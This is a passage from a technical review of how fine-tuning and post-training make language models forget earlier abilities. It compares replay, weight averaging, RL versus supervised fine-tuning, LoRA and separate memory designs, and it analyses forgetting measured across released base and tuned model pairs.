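Similar rises in loss can also come with different drops in scores, depending on the model. Training on German text without replay raised the loss of Qwen3.5-4B by 0.52 nats and lowered its scores by 19.7 points. The same training raised the loss of the larger Qwen3.5-35B by 0.48 nats but lowered its scores by only 9.1 points.

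In the Qwen models, the rise in loss matched the fall in scores less closely. Their pretraining data are not public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data and measured the loss on that. In one run with 65 percent replay and more than double the usual budget, the loss of Qwen3.5-4B rose by 0.003 nats while its scores fell by 5.6 points. With Replay on Demand, the loss of Qwen3.5-9B rose less than with 17 percent fixed replay (0.028 against 0.035 nats), but its scores fell more (6.1 against 5.2 points).

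The distance-and-curvature formula suggests why. Its gradient term is negligible on a model's own pretraining text, but not on text from another corpus $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_q(\theta+\Delta) - \mathcal{L}_q(\theta) \approx g_q^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H_q\Delta$$

Here $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the substitute text. Training on that text makes the first term negative, which can cancel the damage in the second term. When it does, the measured rise is small even if the model's predictions have changed a lot.

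The mismatch was greatest in reasoning and mathematics. On German text, Qwen3.5-9B lost about 10 points on these tasks without replay, about 6 with Replay on Demand, and fewer with fixed replay. On factual knowledge, Replay on Demand did about as well as fixed replay.

Thede and colleagues ran each condition once and warn against reading much into small differences. They also used continued ordinary pretraining rather than instruction tuning. Instruction tuning changes the form of a model's answers much more, so it would presumably weaken the link between loss and scores further.

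### Averaging the old and new weights

Developers can also limit the drift after training is over, by averaging the weights of the old and new models:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{old}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{new}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, for example, the merged model's weights are 40 percent of the way from the old weights to the new ones. Thede and colleagues merged the old Nemotron model with the one they had trained on legal text without replay. The percentages in the table compare each merged model with the fully trained one.

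| $\lambda$ | Improvement on legal text | Rise in general loss (nats) | Fall in scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51% | 0.038 (7%) | 0.0 (0%) |
| 0.4 | 75% | 0.135 (24%) | 0.5 (4%) |
| 0.6 | 92% | 0.256 (46%) | 3.0 (25%) |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.390 (71%) | 6.4 (52%) |
| 1 | 100% | 0.553 (100%) | 12.2 (100%) |

The first 40 percent of the distance brings three quarters of the improvement on legal text but only a quarter of the rise in loss. The distance-and-curvature formula predicts a similar share of the rise, 16 percent if the rise grows with the square of the distance.

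The merged model's scores hold up even better than its general loss. At $\lambda = 0.4$, its loss had risen by 0.135 nats and its scores had fallen by half a point. With 10 percent replay, the loss rose slightly less, by 0.125 nats, but the scores fell by 6.7 points. The merged model had learned less of the legal text, but its scores still fell less for a given rise in loss when the two models had learned about equally. At $\lambda = 0.8$, it predicted legal text about as well as the model with 10 percent replay and had lost about as many points, but its general loss had risen three times as much.

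The same pattern appears in all five combinations of model and text. Including the merged models lowers the correlation between the two measures to between 0.63 and 0.73.

One possible reason is that replay trains the model on the same kind of text used to measure the loss. This lowers the loss directly but protects other abilities only to the extent that they depend on the same predictions, whereas averaging does not favour either the loss or the other abilities.

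Researchers disagree about how averaging compares with other methods. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* found in 2023 that averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between reward and retained ability among a wide range of methods. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, tested averaging after supervised fine-tuning on specialist subjects. Averaging did worse than their own method, which gives some tokens less weight in the loss, and no method removed the trade-off completely. The two studies used different kinds of training and compared averaging with different methods, so both results may be right.

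### Staying close on the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked whether a model's drift on the new task alone predicts forgetting, since nobody can measure its drift on everything it could do before. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, using many different training settings, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, scores on those benchmarks barely changed as the model improved at the new task, but with supervised fine-tuning they fell a lot when the model improved by a similar amount.

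They explain the difference by the answers each method trains on. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and let $S$ be the set of right ones. Among all distributions that give only right answers, the one with the smallest divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ from the old model $p$ is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \quad \text{for } y \text{ in } S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

This distribution excludes the wrong answers and keeps the old model's relative probabilities among the right ones. Reinforcement learning moves the model towards it, because the model generates its own answers and training reinforces the right ones. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the model towards answers from another source, which may also be right but which the old model might almost never have generated.

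Thousands of such runs would take too much compute with a language model, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version with a small image classifier. The classifier is given a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity is a correct answer. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count. They first trained it on this task and on recognising clothes, then on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

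Suppose the classifier gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2 when it sees a 4. It already answers perfectly, so reinforcement learning has nothing to correct. If supervised fine-tuning labels every even digit "0", the classifier might end up with 0.96 for 0 and 0.01 for each of the others. Its accuracy would be no higher, but the divergence between its old and new predictions would be about 2.1 nats.

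In the toy task, a curve based on the KL divergence from the old classifier explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights explained between 34 and 58 percent, depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71 percent.

To test whether the divergence causes forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each image, the distribution of right labels that stayed closest to the old classifier's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from these distributions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on which right answers the classifier learned to give, and the training algorithm mattered only because it influenced those answers.

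Since lower scores might only reflect a change in format, they also compared how each model represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. They used a similarity scale where 1 means that the relations between paragraphs are unchanged. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning had changed how the model processed unrelated text, although a changed representation can still contain the same facts.

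These results are weak evidence about pretraining loss, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task and not on web pages. They also fit poorly with InstructGPT, where a hundredfold stronger KL penalty on the model's answers failed to restore the old scores. Low divergence on the new task may indicate that old abilities are preserved when it results from the choice of answers, but forcing it with a penalty may do little to protect them.

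### A weaker correlation in a second study

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They tested each model on the other two tasks, and on mathematics and safety.

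Supervised fine-tuning on Countdown raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Countdown by 25.5 points and lowered its average on the other tests by 36.4. Reinforcement learning raised its Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points with no decline elsewhere. Leaving out the KL penalty made little difference to reinforcement learning, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the fall in scores. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.96 of Shenfeld and colleagues, which is the share of variation explained. Squaring 0.52 gives 0.27, so a straight line through Chen and colleagues' points would explain about 27 percent of the variation, compared with 96 percent in the toy task and 71 percent in the earlier language models.

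Much of the remaining gap comes from differences in how the experiments were designed. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best figure from one small network and one task. Chen and colleagues pooled 18 runs from two models, three tasks and three training methods. Their divergences ranged from 0.4 to 48 on MMLU and from 35 to 1,255 on Countdown, although scores fell by similar amounts. The correlation for each task, calculated from their published figures, is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

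Even so, KL divergence mainly distinguished reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues used two versions of supervised fine-tuning, one on answers from a much larger model and one on correct answers the model itself had given before training. The version with the larger divergence lost more points in only two of the six comparisons between them. On MMLU, for example, the small Llama model had a divergence of 48.4 and lost 28.9 points when trained on the larger model's answers, but had a divergence of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points when trained on its own.

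Another test also gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, a 2026 paper, compared KL divergence with forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On one dataset, larger divergence went with moderately more forgetting, but on another it often went with less. Each correlation was calculated from only six runs, so it would have to be above about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The correlation of 0.75 for IFEval is therefore not significant.

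Having the model write new answers during training seems to matter more than the penalty or the exact algorithm. Training on answers the model had written once, at the start, still caused severe forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers before each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting and reached similar or better accuracy on the new task.

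They illustrate the idea with a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. Supervised fine-tuning stretched the second curve towards its target and drew probability away from the first, which lost 12 percentage points of its overlap with the old knowledge. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve and left the first almost intact. When a single curve represented both, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. It also caused forgetting when the target was very far away. The protection in the simulation therefore depends on the new task having its own component, much as Tibrewal and colleagues suppose that facts are safe in a separate memory. The simulation does not show whether a real network has such components.

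### Smaller learning rates and LoRA

A lower learning rate keeps the weights closer to their old values. Lin, Wang and colleagues found that it can greatly reduce the fall in general scores while the model learns a specialist subject about as well. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, the model also forgot less, but it was less accurate on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

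The damage from supervised fine-tuning varies too much between recipes for a single figure to describe it. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), general scores fell by 33.2 points on average. One model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 40.6 to 65.0 percent, but it stopped following instructions on how to format its answers. This kind of fall in general scores may reflect a change in the model's behaviour more than a loss of knowledge.

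LoRA limits the change differently, by training only small added matrices. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. Models trained with LoRA usually learned less of the new subject but kept more of their old abilities.

However, LoRA does not guarantee that a model stays close to the original. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports very significant forgetting with standard LoRA. Adding a weak KL penalty and replaying text similar to the pretraining data reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new material just as well. A penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated forgetting but slowed learning slightly. The original weights were frozen in every case, but freezing them was not enough to preserve the model's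 behaviour, because the added matrices can change its predictions as much as updating the weights would. Models that freeze a backbone and add a memory may have the same problem.

### Better answers with a worse held-out loss

Loss can also rise during instruction tuning while the model's answers improve. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers, the loss on held-out answers began to rise after one pass through the data. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving. They chose the final models by reward score, which predicted people's preferences better than the loss did.

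Zhou and colleagues saw something similar in *LIMA*, a 2023 study that fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Perplexity on held-out answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, rose as the model's own answers improved, so they selected the final version by judging its answers.

Both studies measured loss on answers to requests, so the loss that rose was instruction loss, not pretraining loss. Loss on web pages could also rise if repeated training makes a model overconfident in its preferred wording.

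## Experiments that keep knowledge in a separate memory

Replay and KL penalties protect old abilities by limiting how much the whole network changes. Tibrewal and colleagues instead propose a division of labour between memory and backbone that would let the backbone change freely. Their proposal makes three claims: a memory can hold a model's facts, keeping them there protects them from later training, and this separation is why their memory model's pretraining loss rose more. Other experiments give good evidence for the first claim. They also show that separation can prevent forgetting, but mainly in models whose backbone stays frozen. There is no direct evidence that separation raises the pretraining loss.

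### What a division of labour predicts

If the bank holds the facts and the backbone handles grammar and style, removing the bank should harm answers to factual questions much more than fluent writing. The router should also pick mostly the same memory chapters for a given question before and after tuning. Tuning the backbone alone should change the model's writing but not its factual knowledge.

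Tibrewal and colleagues tested only the last prediction. They tuned the model with its bank frozen, but the scores were too close to chance to settle the question. They left tests of the other two predictions, such as deleting chapters and tracking which ones the router selects, to future work, so evidence on those has to come from other memory designs.

### How a memory layer looks up a fact

A memory layer contains a large number of slots, each with its own learned key and value. It reads them by attention, as the bank of Tibrewal and colleagues does, except that every token selects its own slots:

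$$I = \mathrm{TopK}(Kq), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(K_I\,q), \qquad y = s\,V_I$$

Here $q$ is the token's query, and $K$ and $V$ contain all the keys and values. The layer finds the set $I$ of the $k$ keys that match the query best and outputs $y$, the average of their values, weighted by $s$. The other slots have no effect on that token.

Comparing every query with every key would be too slow in a memory with millions of slots. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by splitting the query in two. For example, the layer can compare the first half with 1,024 half-keys and the second half with another 1,024. Each pairing of a half-key from the first set with one from the second makes a full key, whose score is the sum of the two half scores. The layer can therefore search 1,048,576 slots with 2,048 short comparisons.

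In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced three of a transformer's feed-forward layers with memory layers that share one pool of slots. They compared this model with an ordinary model and with a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token through only some of them. The table shows their results for a base model of 1.3 billion parameters. Natural Questions, like TriviaQA, tests factual recall, and PIQA tests physical common sense with two-option questions.

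| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| Memory, 1 million slots | 3.4 | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory, 64 million slots | 138.7 | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |

With about the same number of parameters, the memory model beat the mixture-of-experts model by 11 points on TriviaQA but by less than 2 points on PIQA. Extra parameters therefore helped factual recall more as memory slots than as experts.

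When Berges and colleagues let three layers read from the memory pool instead of one, the loss on training text fell only from 2.11 to 2.06 nats, while the loss on TriviaQA answers fell from 8.34 to 7.20. The average loss would therefore have hidden much of the benefit. But they did not test a model with its memory removed, so their results show that a memory helps a model learn facts, but not where the model stores them.

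### Switching the memory off

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, did switch a memory off. Their design, Engram, comes from Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek. It looks up the last two and the last three tokens of the text, after removing differences such as capital letters. Fixed hash functions turn these short sequences into addresses in large tables of learned vectors. At the end of "the Milky Way", for example, the model fetches the vectors for that phrase. A gate then decides how much of the fetched vector $e$ to add to the token's current vector $h$:

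$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $W_K$ is a learned matrix, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, the gate $\alpha$ can fall close to 0.

An Engram model's lookup addresses depend only on the text, so tuning the backbone cannot send a lookup to the wrong slot. Tuning can still change the gate or how later layers use the retrieved vector. The memory bank of Tibrewal and colleagues lacks this protection because its routers and queries depend on the backbone's vectors, which tuning can change.

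The main Engram model has 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the memory. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed the memory's output at test time, the model kept 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual benchmarks, with TriviaQA the lowest. On reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer, it kept 81 to 93 percent. We would expect this pattern if the memory held facts and the rest of the model handled fluency, though reading comprehension is only an indirect measure of fluency. Cheng and colleagues did not report the loss on ordinary text with the memory off.

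Cheng and colleagues conclude that the memory is the model's main store of facts. They warn that switching it off also disturbs the later layers, because the backbone was never trained without it. They therefore focused on factual recall and reading comprehension, where the effects were clearest.

Switching off the memory in an Engram model shows that factual recall depends on the memory, but not that the memory contains the facts. The gate opens mostly at the end of names and stock phrases, so the memory may instead help the model identify what they refer to. An ordinary transformer can need about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one particular person. If the memory does this in an Engram model, switching it off could leave the model unable to identify whom a question is about, even if the facts about her are in the backbone.

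A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size but without Engram memory scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, against 50.7 for Engram. A transformer can evidently learn most of these facts without a separate memory, but one that has a memory comes to depend on it. Engram's advantage was larger on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored 55.9 against 50.9. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers having less recognition work to do. Engram's fifth layer most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the other model.

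They also compared the two designs at equal pretraining loss. Engram reached the other model's final loss of 1.63 nats after 46,000 steps instead of 50,000. Both models then had the same further training on long documents. On a test of finding several items hidden in a long text, Engram scored 97.0 and the other model 84.2, so pretraining loss can be a poor guide to ability when models have different architectures. Du and colleagues restricted their curve of score against loss to models that share an architecture, whereas the memory and dense models of Tibrewal and colleagues have different ones.

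Ordinary transformers, which have no separate memory, can also lose memorised content without losing much fluency. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) located the parameters in one such model, Pythia-1B, that contributed most to its recall of memorised passages. Setting a tiny share of the model's parameters to zero almost stopped it from reciting the passages. In the smaller interventions, the loss on other text changed by less than 0.1. Reciting a passage is not the same as knowing a fact, but this makes selective damage alone weak evidence for a special memory component.

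### Tuning one part of an ordinary transformer

Researchers can also use an ordinary transformer to test the prediction about tuning only the backbone. A common hypothesis is that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories and hold most factual associations. If so, training only the attention layers should teach a model a new task and leave its facts intact.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trained different parts of a model on a mixture of questions the model could already answer and questions about new facts, then tested the model on facts outside that mixture.

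| Parameters trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.931 |
| Feed-forward only | 0.941 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| All | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.780 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Training only the attention layers preserved far more of the held-out facts, as the hypothesis predicts, but those layers learned almost none of the new facts. In the last row, where the data contained no new facts, the model kept even more of its old ones, although every parameter was free to change. This suggests that learning new facts caused most of the forgetting, and that freezing the feed-forward layers helped largely by preventing the model from learning them.

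An ordinary model may keep its knowledge without a separate memory if the tuning data mostly teaches it a new format. But the conversations Tibrewal and colleagues used probably contained many facts their small models had never learned.

### Updating only a few memory slots

The clearest evidence that a memory can hold facts comes from Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory of a million slots had replaced one feed-forward layer before pretraining. They taught it 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, one at a time, with several paraphrases of each. At each step they updated only 500 slots and froze everything else.

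To choose the slots, they borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document:

$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\ln\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch reads slot $i$, $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that read the slot. If all 1,000 read it, the logarithm is zero, so the slot gets the lowest possible score. If only nine do, the logarithm is 4.6. The method therefore favours slots that are read often for the new fact but rarely for general text.

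Lin and colleagues measured forgetting on Natural Questions, which they did not use in training. Scores fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning, by 71 percent with LoRA and by 11 percent with sparse memory updates, although the model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method. These falls are relative to a low starting score, about 0.14 out of 1 for the ordinary model. The methods used different optimisers, but the sparse method still caused less forgetting when all of them used the same one.

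Only the chosen slots changed, so the newly learned information must be in them. This is stronger evidence than switching a memory off, but it applies to facts taught after pretraining and does not show that the memory already held most of the facts from pretraining. A typical fact involved 100 to 500 slots, and for two of the three examples shown, updating 25 was enough for the model to answer the question. The slots involved often lined up with the ends of names.

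Adding a memory did not by itself prevent forgetting. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole memory model, its loss on GSM8K solutions ended at 3.87 nats, compared with less than 1.5 for sparse updates. Even with the backbone frozen, updating every slot that a batch read caused more forgetting than updating only the selected ones. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already pretrained models and likewise found little forgetting after sparse updates but severe damage on GSM8K after full fine-tuning.

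These results support keeping knowledge in a separate memory as a way to limit interference. However, the sparse method updates a small part of the memory and keeps the backbone fixed, while in the experiment by Tibrewal and colleagues the backbone changed and the memory changed little or not at all.

### Freezing the backbone and training a new memory

*MemSFT*, from July 2026, also freezes the backbone, but its memory is a second language model. For biology, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter memory on half a million examples, many about DNA, RNA or protein sequences. At each position in an answer, they searched the training set for similar contexts and collected the tokens that came next. The memory learned to predict both these collected tokens and the correct token.

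When the system writes an answer, both models read the same text and a small network, the router, mixes their predictions:

$$p(y) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\mathrm{backbone}}(y) + \lambda\,p_{\mathrm{memory}}(y)$$

The router sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each token. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the backbone. IFEval tests instruction following, C-Eval tests knowledge in Chinese, and INCLUDE tests knowledge in many languages.

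| Test | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Frozen backbone with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5.1 | 37.3 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | 84.5 | 47.3 | 84.1 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5 | 85.2 | 96.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 88.0 | 74.9 | 87.8 |
| C-Eval | 79.3 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| INCLUDE | 55.5 | 50.8 | 58.2 |
| Average without biology | 80.6 | 67.0 | 81.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's average score by 13.5 points, and more than half of that drop came from IFEval. The C-Eval score fell by only 2.3 points. Much of the damage was therefore to instruction following, which a separate memory for facts would not obviously protect. Freezing the backbone does protect it, because the backbone keeps all its existing abilities.

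The design largely guarantees this retention. When $\lambda$ is zero, the system makes the same predictions as the original model. For other values, the earlier bound for a mixture of web and chat predictors also applies, so the memory can add at most $-\ln(1-\lambda)$ nats to the loss at any token. That is 0.11 nats when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 1.20 nats when $\lambda$ is 0.7. The researchers also trained the router on both general and biology examples, with a loss term that pushed $\lambda$ down on the general ones.

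With Qwen3-14B as the backbone, fixing $\lambda$ at 0.1 instead of letting the router set it kept the general average at 83.2 but brought almost no gain in biology. Fixing it at 0.7 raised the biology score to 29.7 but lowered the general average to 44.3. The learned router did better than either setting on both measures, scoring 42.9 in biology and 83.6 on the general tests. The backbone's parameters never changed, so setting $\lambda$ back to zero would completely reverse the fall to 44.3. A large drop in benchmark scores can thus occur with all of the original knowledge still in place.

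Attaching a second model trained on the subject would probably help whatever its training method. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same text with the same amount of computation. One learned only by ordinary next-token prediction, while the other also learned to imitate a search of the training text, as in *MemSFT*. They then attached each copy to a frozen backbone in the same way.

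| Test | Size of backbone | Backbone alone | With ordinary model | With memory model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1.7 billion | 5.39 | 13.00 | 23.21 |
| Biology | 8 billion | 4.82 | 11.31 | 20.02 |
| Law | 1.7 billion | 26.86 | 29.10 | 30.78 |
| Law | 8 billion | 32.67 | 37.98 | 41.91 |

Adding the ordinary specialist model produced about 43 percent of the memory's gain in biology and 57 percent in law. So roughly half of the benefit came from adding any specialist model, and the rest came from the memory's special training. That training also made the biology memory better at reproducing its training text. When Wei and colleagues hid a four-word phrase from a training example, the memory completed it exactly in 56.5 percent of cases, compared with 22.6 percent for the ordinary model.

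The control confirms that this training stores more information, but it does not test whether separation prevents forgetting, because the backbone was frozen in both versions. The benefit also extended beyond facts. In another experiment, a memory trained on general text raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's TriviaQA score from 8.3 to 17.1, and a similar memory raised a smaller model's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by 3.3 points.

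### Other reasons for the higher pretraining loss

None of these experiments compares the pretraining loss of models with and without a memory after instruction tuning. The designs that best protect old abilities also freeze the backbone, which should keep the pretraining loss low, so they provide no reason to expect that successfully separating knowledge would raise it. The idea that a memory frees the backbone to drift further remains untested. There are also at least two rival explanations for the rise that Tibrewal and colleagues measured.

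The simplest is that tuning disturbs the memory model's smaller backbone more. In the formula of Bethune and colleagues, the main part of the rise in loss shrinks with the number of parameters as $N^{-\alpha}$. With their $\alpha$ of 0.61 for computer code, a backbone of 148 million parameters should have a larger rise than the dense model, with 203 million, by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{203}{148}\right)^{0.61} \approx 1.21$$

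The measured rise was 2.1 times as large, which would require an $\alpha$ of about 2.3. If the bank and the other memory parameters are also counted, the memory model is the larger of the two, and the formula predicts a smaller rise. Size alone therefore does not seem to explain the measured rise, although the formula describes ordinary transformers trained on plain text and may not apply here.

Fine-tuning does not always harm larger models less. In the biology experiments of *MemSFT*, full fine-tuning lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 13.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 31.4 for the 14-billion one and 25.6 for the 32-billion one. With LoRA, the drop shrank with size, from 17.1 to 9.6 to 3.7 points. These benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about pretraining loss.

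The other possibility is that tuning interfered with how the model read its bank. Before tuning, the memory model had a loss of 2.79 nats, about 0.13 lower than the same backbone trained without a bank, which had 2.92. If tuning changed the backbone's vectors enough to make the router choose unsuitable chapters, the model would lose some or all of that benefit. Losing all of it would account for about 60 percent of the difference between the two models' rises in loss. The effect could be larger, because a backbone that has learned to rely on a memory may do worse without it than one that never had it, as the Engram experiment suggests.

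On this account, the pretraining loss rose more because the memory had become less useful, not because it kept the facts unchanged. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the loss on web pages with the memory bank on and off, before and after tuning. If the bank lowered the loss as much after tuning as before, reads from it would still work, and the extra rise would have to come from the backbone. If the bank lowered the loss by less, damaged reads would explain at least part of the rise.

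## Released models compared before and after post-training

Many developers release a base model together with a post-trained version, so anyone can test both on the same questions. Most of these pairs are far larger than the models of Tibrewal and colleagues, and they show what full commercial post-training does. On most factual subjects, the tuned versions score about as well as their base models. Although the scores are similar, several percent of the answers change from right to wrong, while others change from wrong to right. Tuned models are also clearly worse at some tasks, such as predicting how people will behave. The results for any pair depend heavily on how evaluators prompt each model.

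### Small models lost ability and large ones gained

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) published an early comparison across model sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They applied RLHF to their own models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and TriviaQA. RLHF severely lowered the small models' scores. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. These larger models avoided a decline without the replay of pretraining data that Ouyang and colleagues had used to prevent one.

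The large models' gain disappeared once the base models were also given worked examples, which show a model what kind of answer the evaluator wants. RLHF had therefore probably taught the large models to recognise the task and added little ability. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, the only one of the seven that asks for a fact without providing answer options or a passage to read, so the higher average doesn't show that recall of facts was unharmed.

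Bai and colleagues warned that research on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Their warning applies to much of the evidence on pretraining loss, which comes from models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters.

### Counting the answers that change

A model that forgets 80 answers and learns 80 others has the same score as before. To detect such changes, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares the models in nearly 30 pairs question by question. It defines forgetting, $F$, as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and backward transfer as the share that changes from wrong to right.

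Lucky guesses inflate both numbers. Suppose that a model either knows the answer or picks one of $k$ options at random. Every $k-1$ wrong guesses then come with one lucky one on average, so a model with accuracy $a$ has guessed correctly on a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

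They subtract this from $F$, and set the result to zero if it is negative.

For example, let accuracy on four-option questions fall from 80 to 70 percent, with every change going from right to wrong. Then $F$ is 10 points. The share of lucky guesses before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7 percent, and multiplying it by the later error rate of 0.30 gives 2 points. Subtracting these leaves 8 points of forgetting. (Both the final paper and the 2025 preprint give about 6 for this example, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

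The correction can also remove too little. Imagine a model that knows half of the questions, guesses at the rest, and loses nothing in training. On the unknown half, a quarter of its first guesses are right, and three quarters of those turn wrong when it guesses again:

$$0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.094$$

The model's accuracy is 62.5 percent both times, so the formula subtracts only $0.125 \times 0.375 = 0.047$. This leaves 4.7 points of measured forgetting, even though the model forgot nothing. The formula assumes that a lucky guess is as likely as any other answer to be wrong the second time, but a model that guessed on a question the first time will often have to guess again, and that guess will usually be wrong.

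Real models do not guess afresh each time, so the error is probably smaller in practice. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed, had 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 of backward transfer. For a model with its level of knowledge, the calculation above gives about 3.1 points of each. An ordinary base model and its tuned version differ much more, and their guesses presumably agree less often.

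Harmon and colleagues tested each model at least three times and also used a second measure that counts a question only if two runs agree on it both before and after training. This second measure correlated strongly with the corrected measure and gave similar patterns across subjects. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between subjects, although it may still add a few points to every figure.

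### What Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 lost

The table gives the results for instruction tuning by the models' own developers. "Known answers" is the estimated percentage of questions that a model answered correctly without guessing. Forgetting and backward transfer are in percentage points, after the correction.

| Model | Known before | Known after | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
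| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2 | 52.7 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6 | 62.1 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 71.3 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3 | 74.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5 | 55.1 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

Every model's average score rose slightly after post-training, so comparing averages alone would have shown no forgetting. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose by 0.6 points, but more than a fifth of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

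Larger Qwen models forgot less. Forgetting fell from 8.5 points in the 3B model to 6.7 points in the 32B model. The relative difference was greater because the 3B model started with less knowledge. It forgot about 17 percent of what it had known, compared with about 9 percent for the 32B model.

The losses were uneven across subjects:

| Subject group | Forgetting, 3B | Forgetting, 32B | Backward transfer, 32B |
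|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 11.7 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| Mathematics (multiple choice) | 7.7 | 4.5 | 15.9 |

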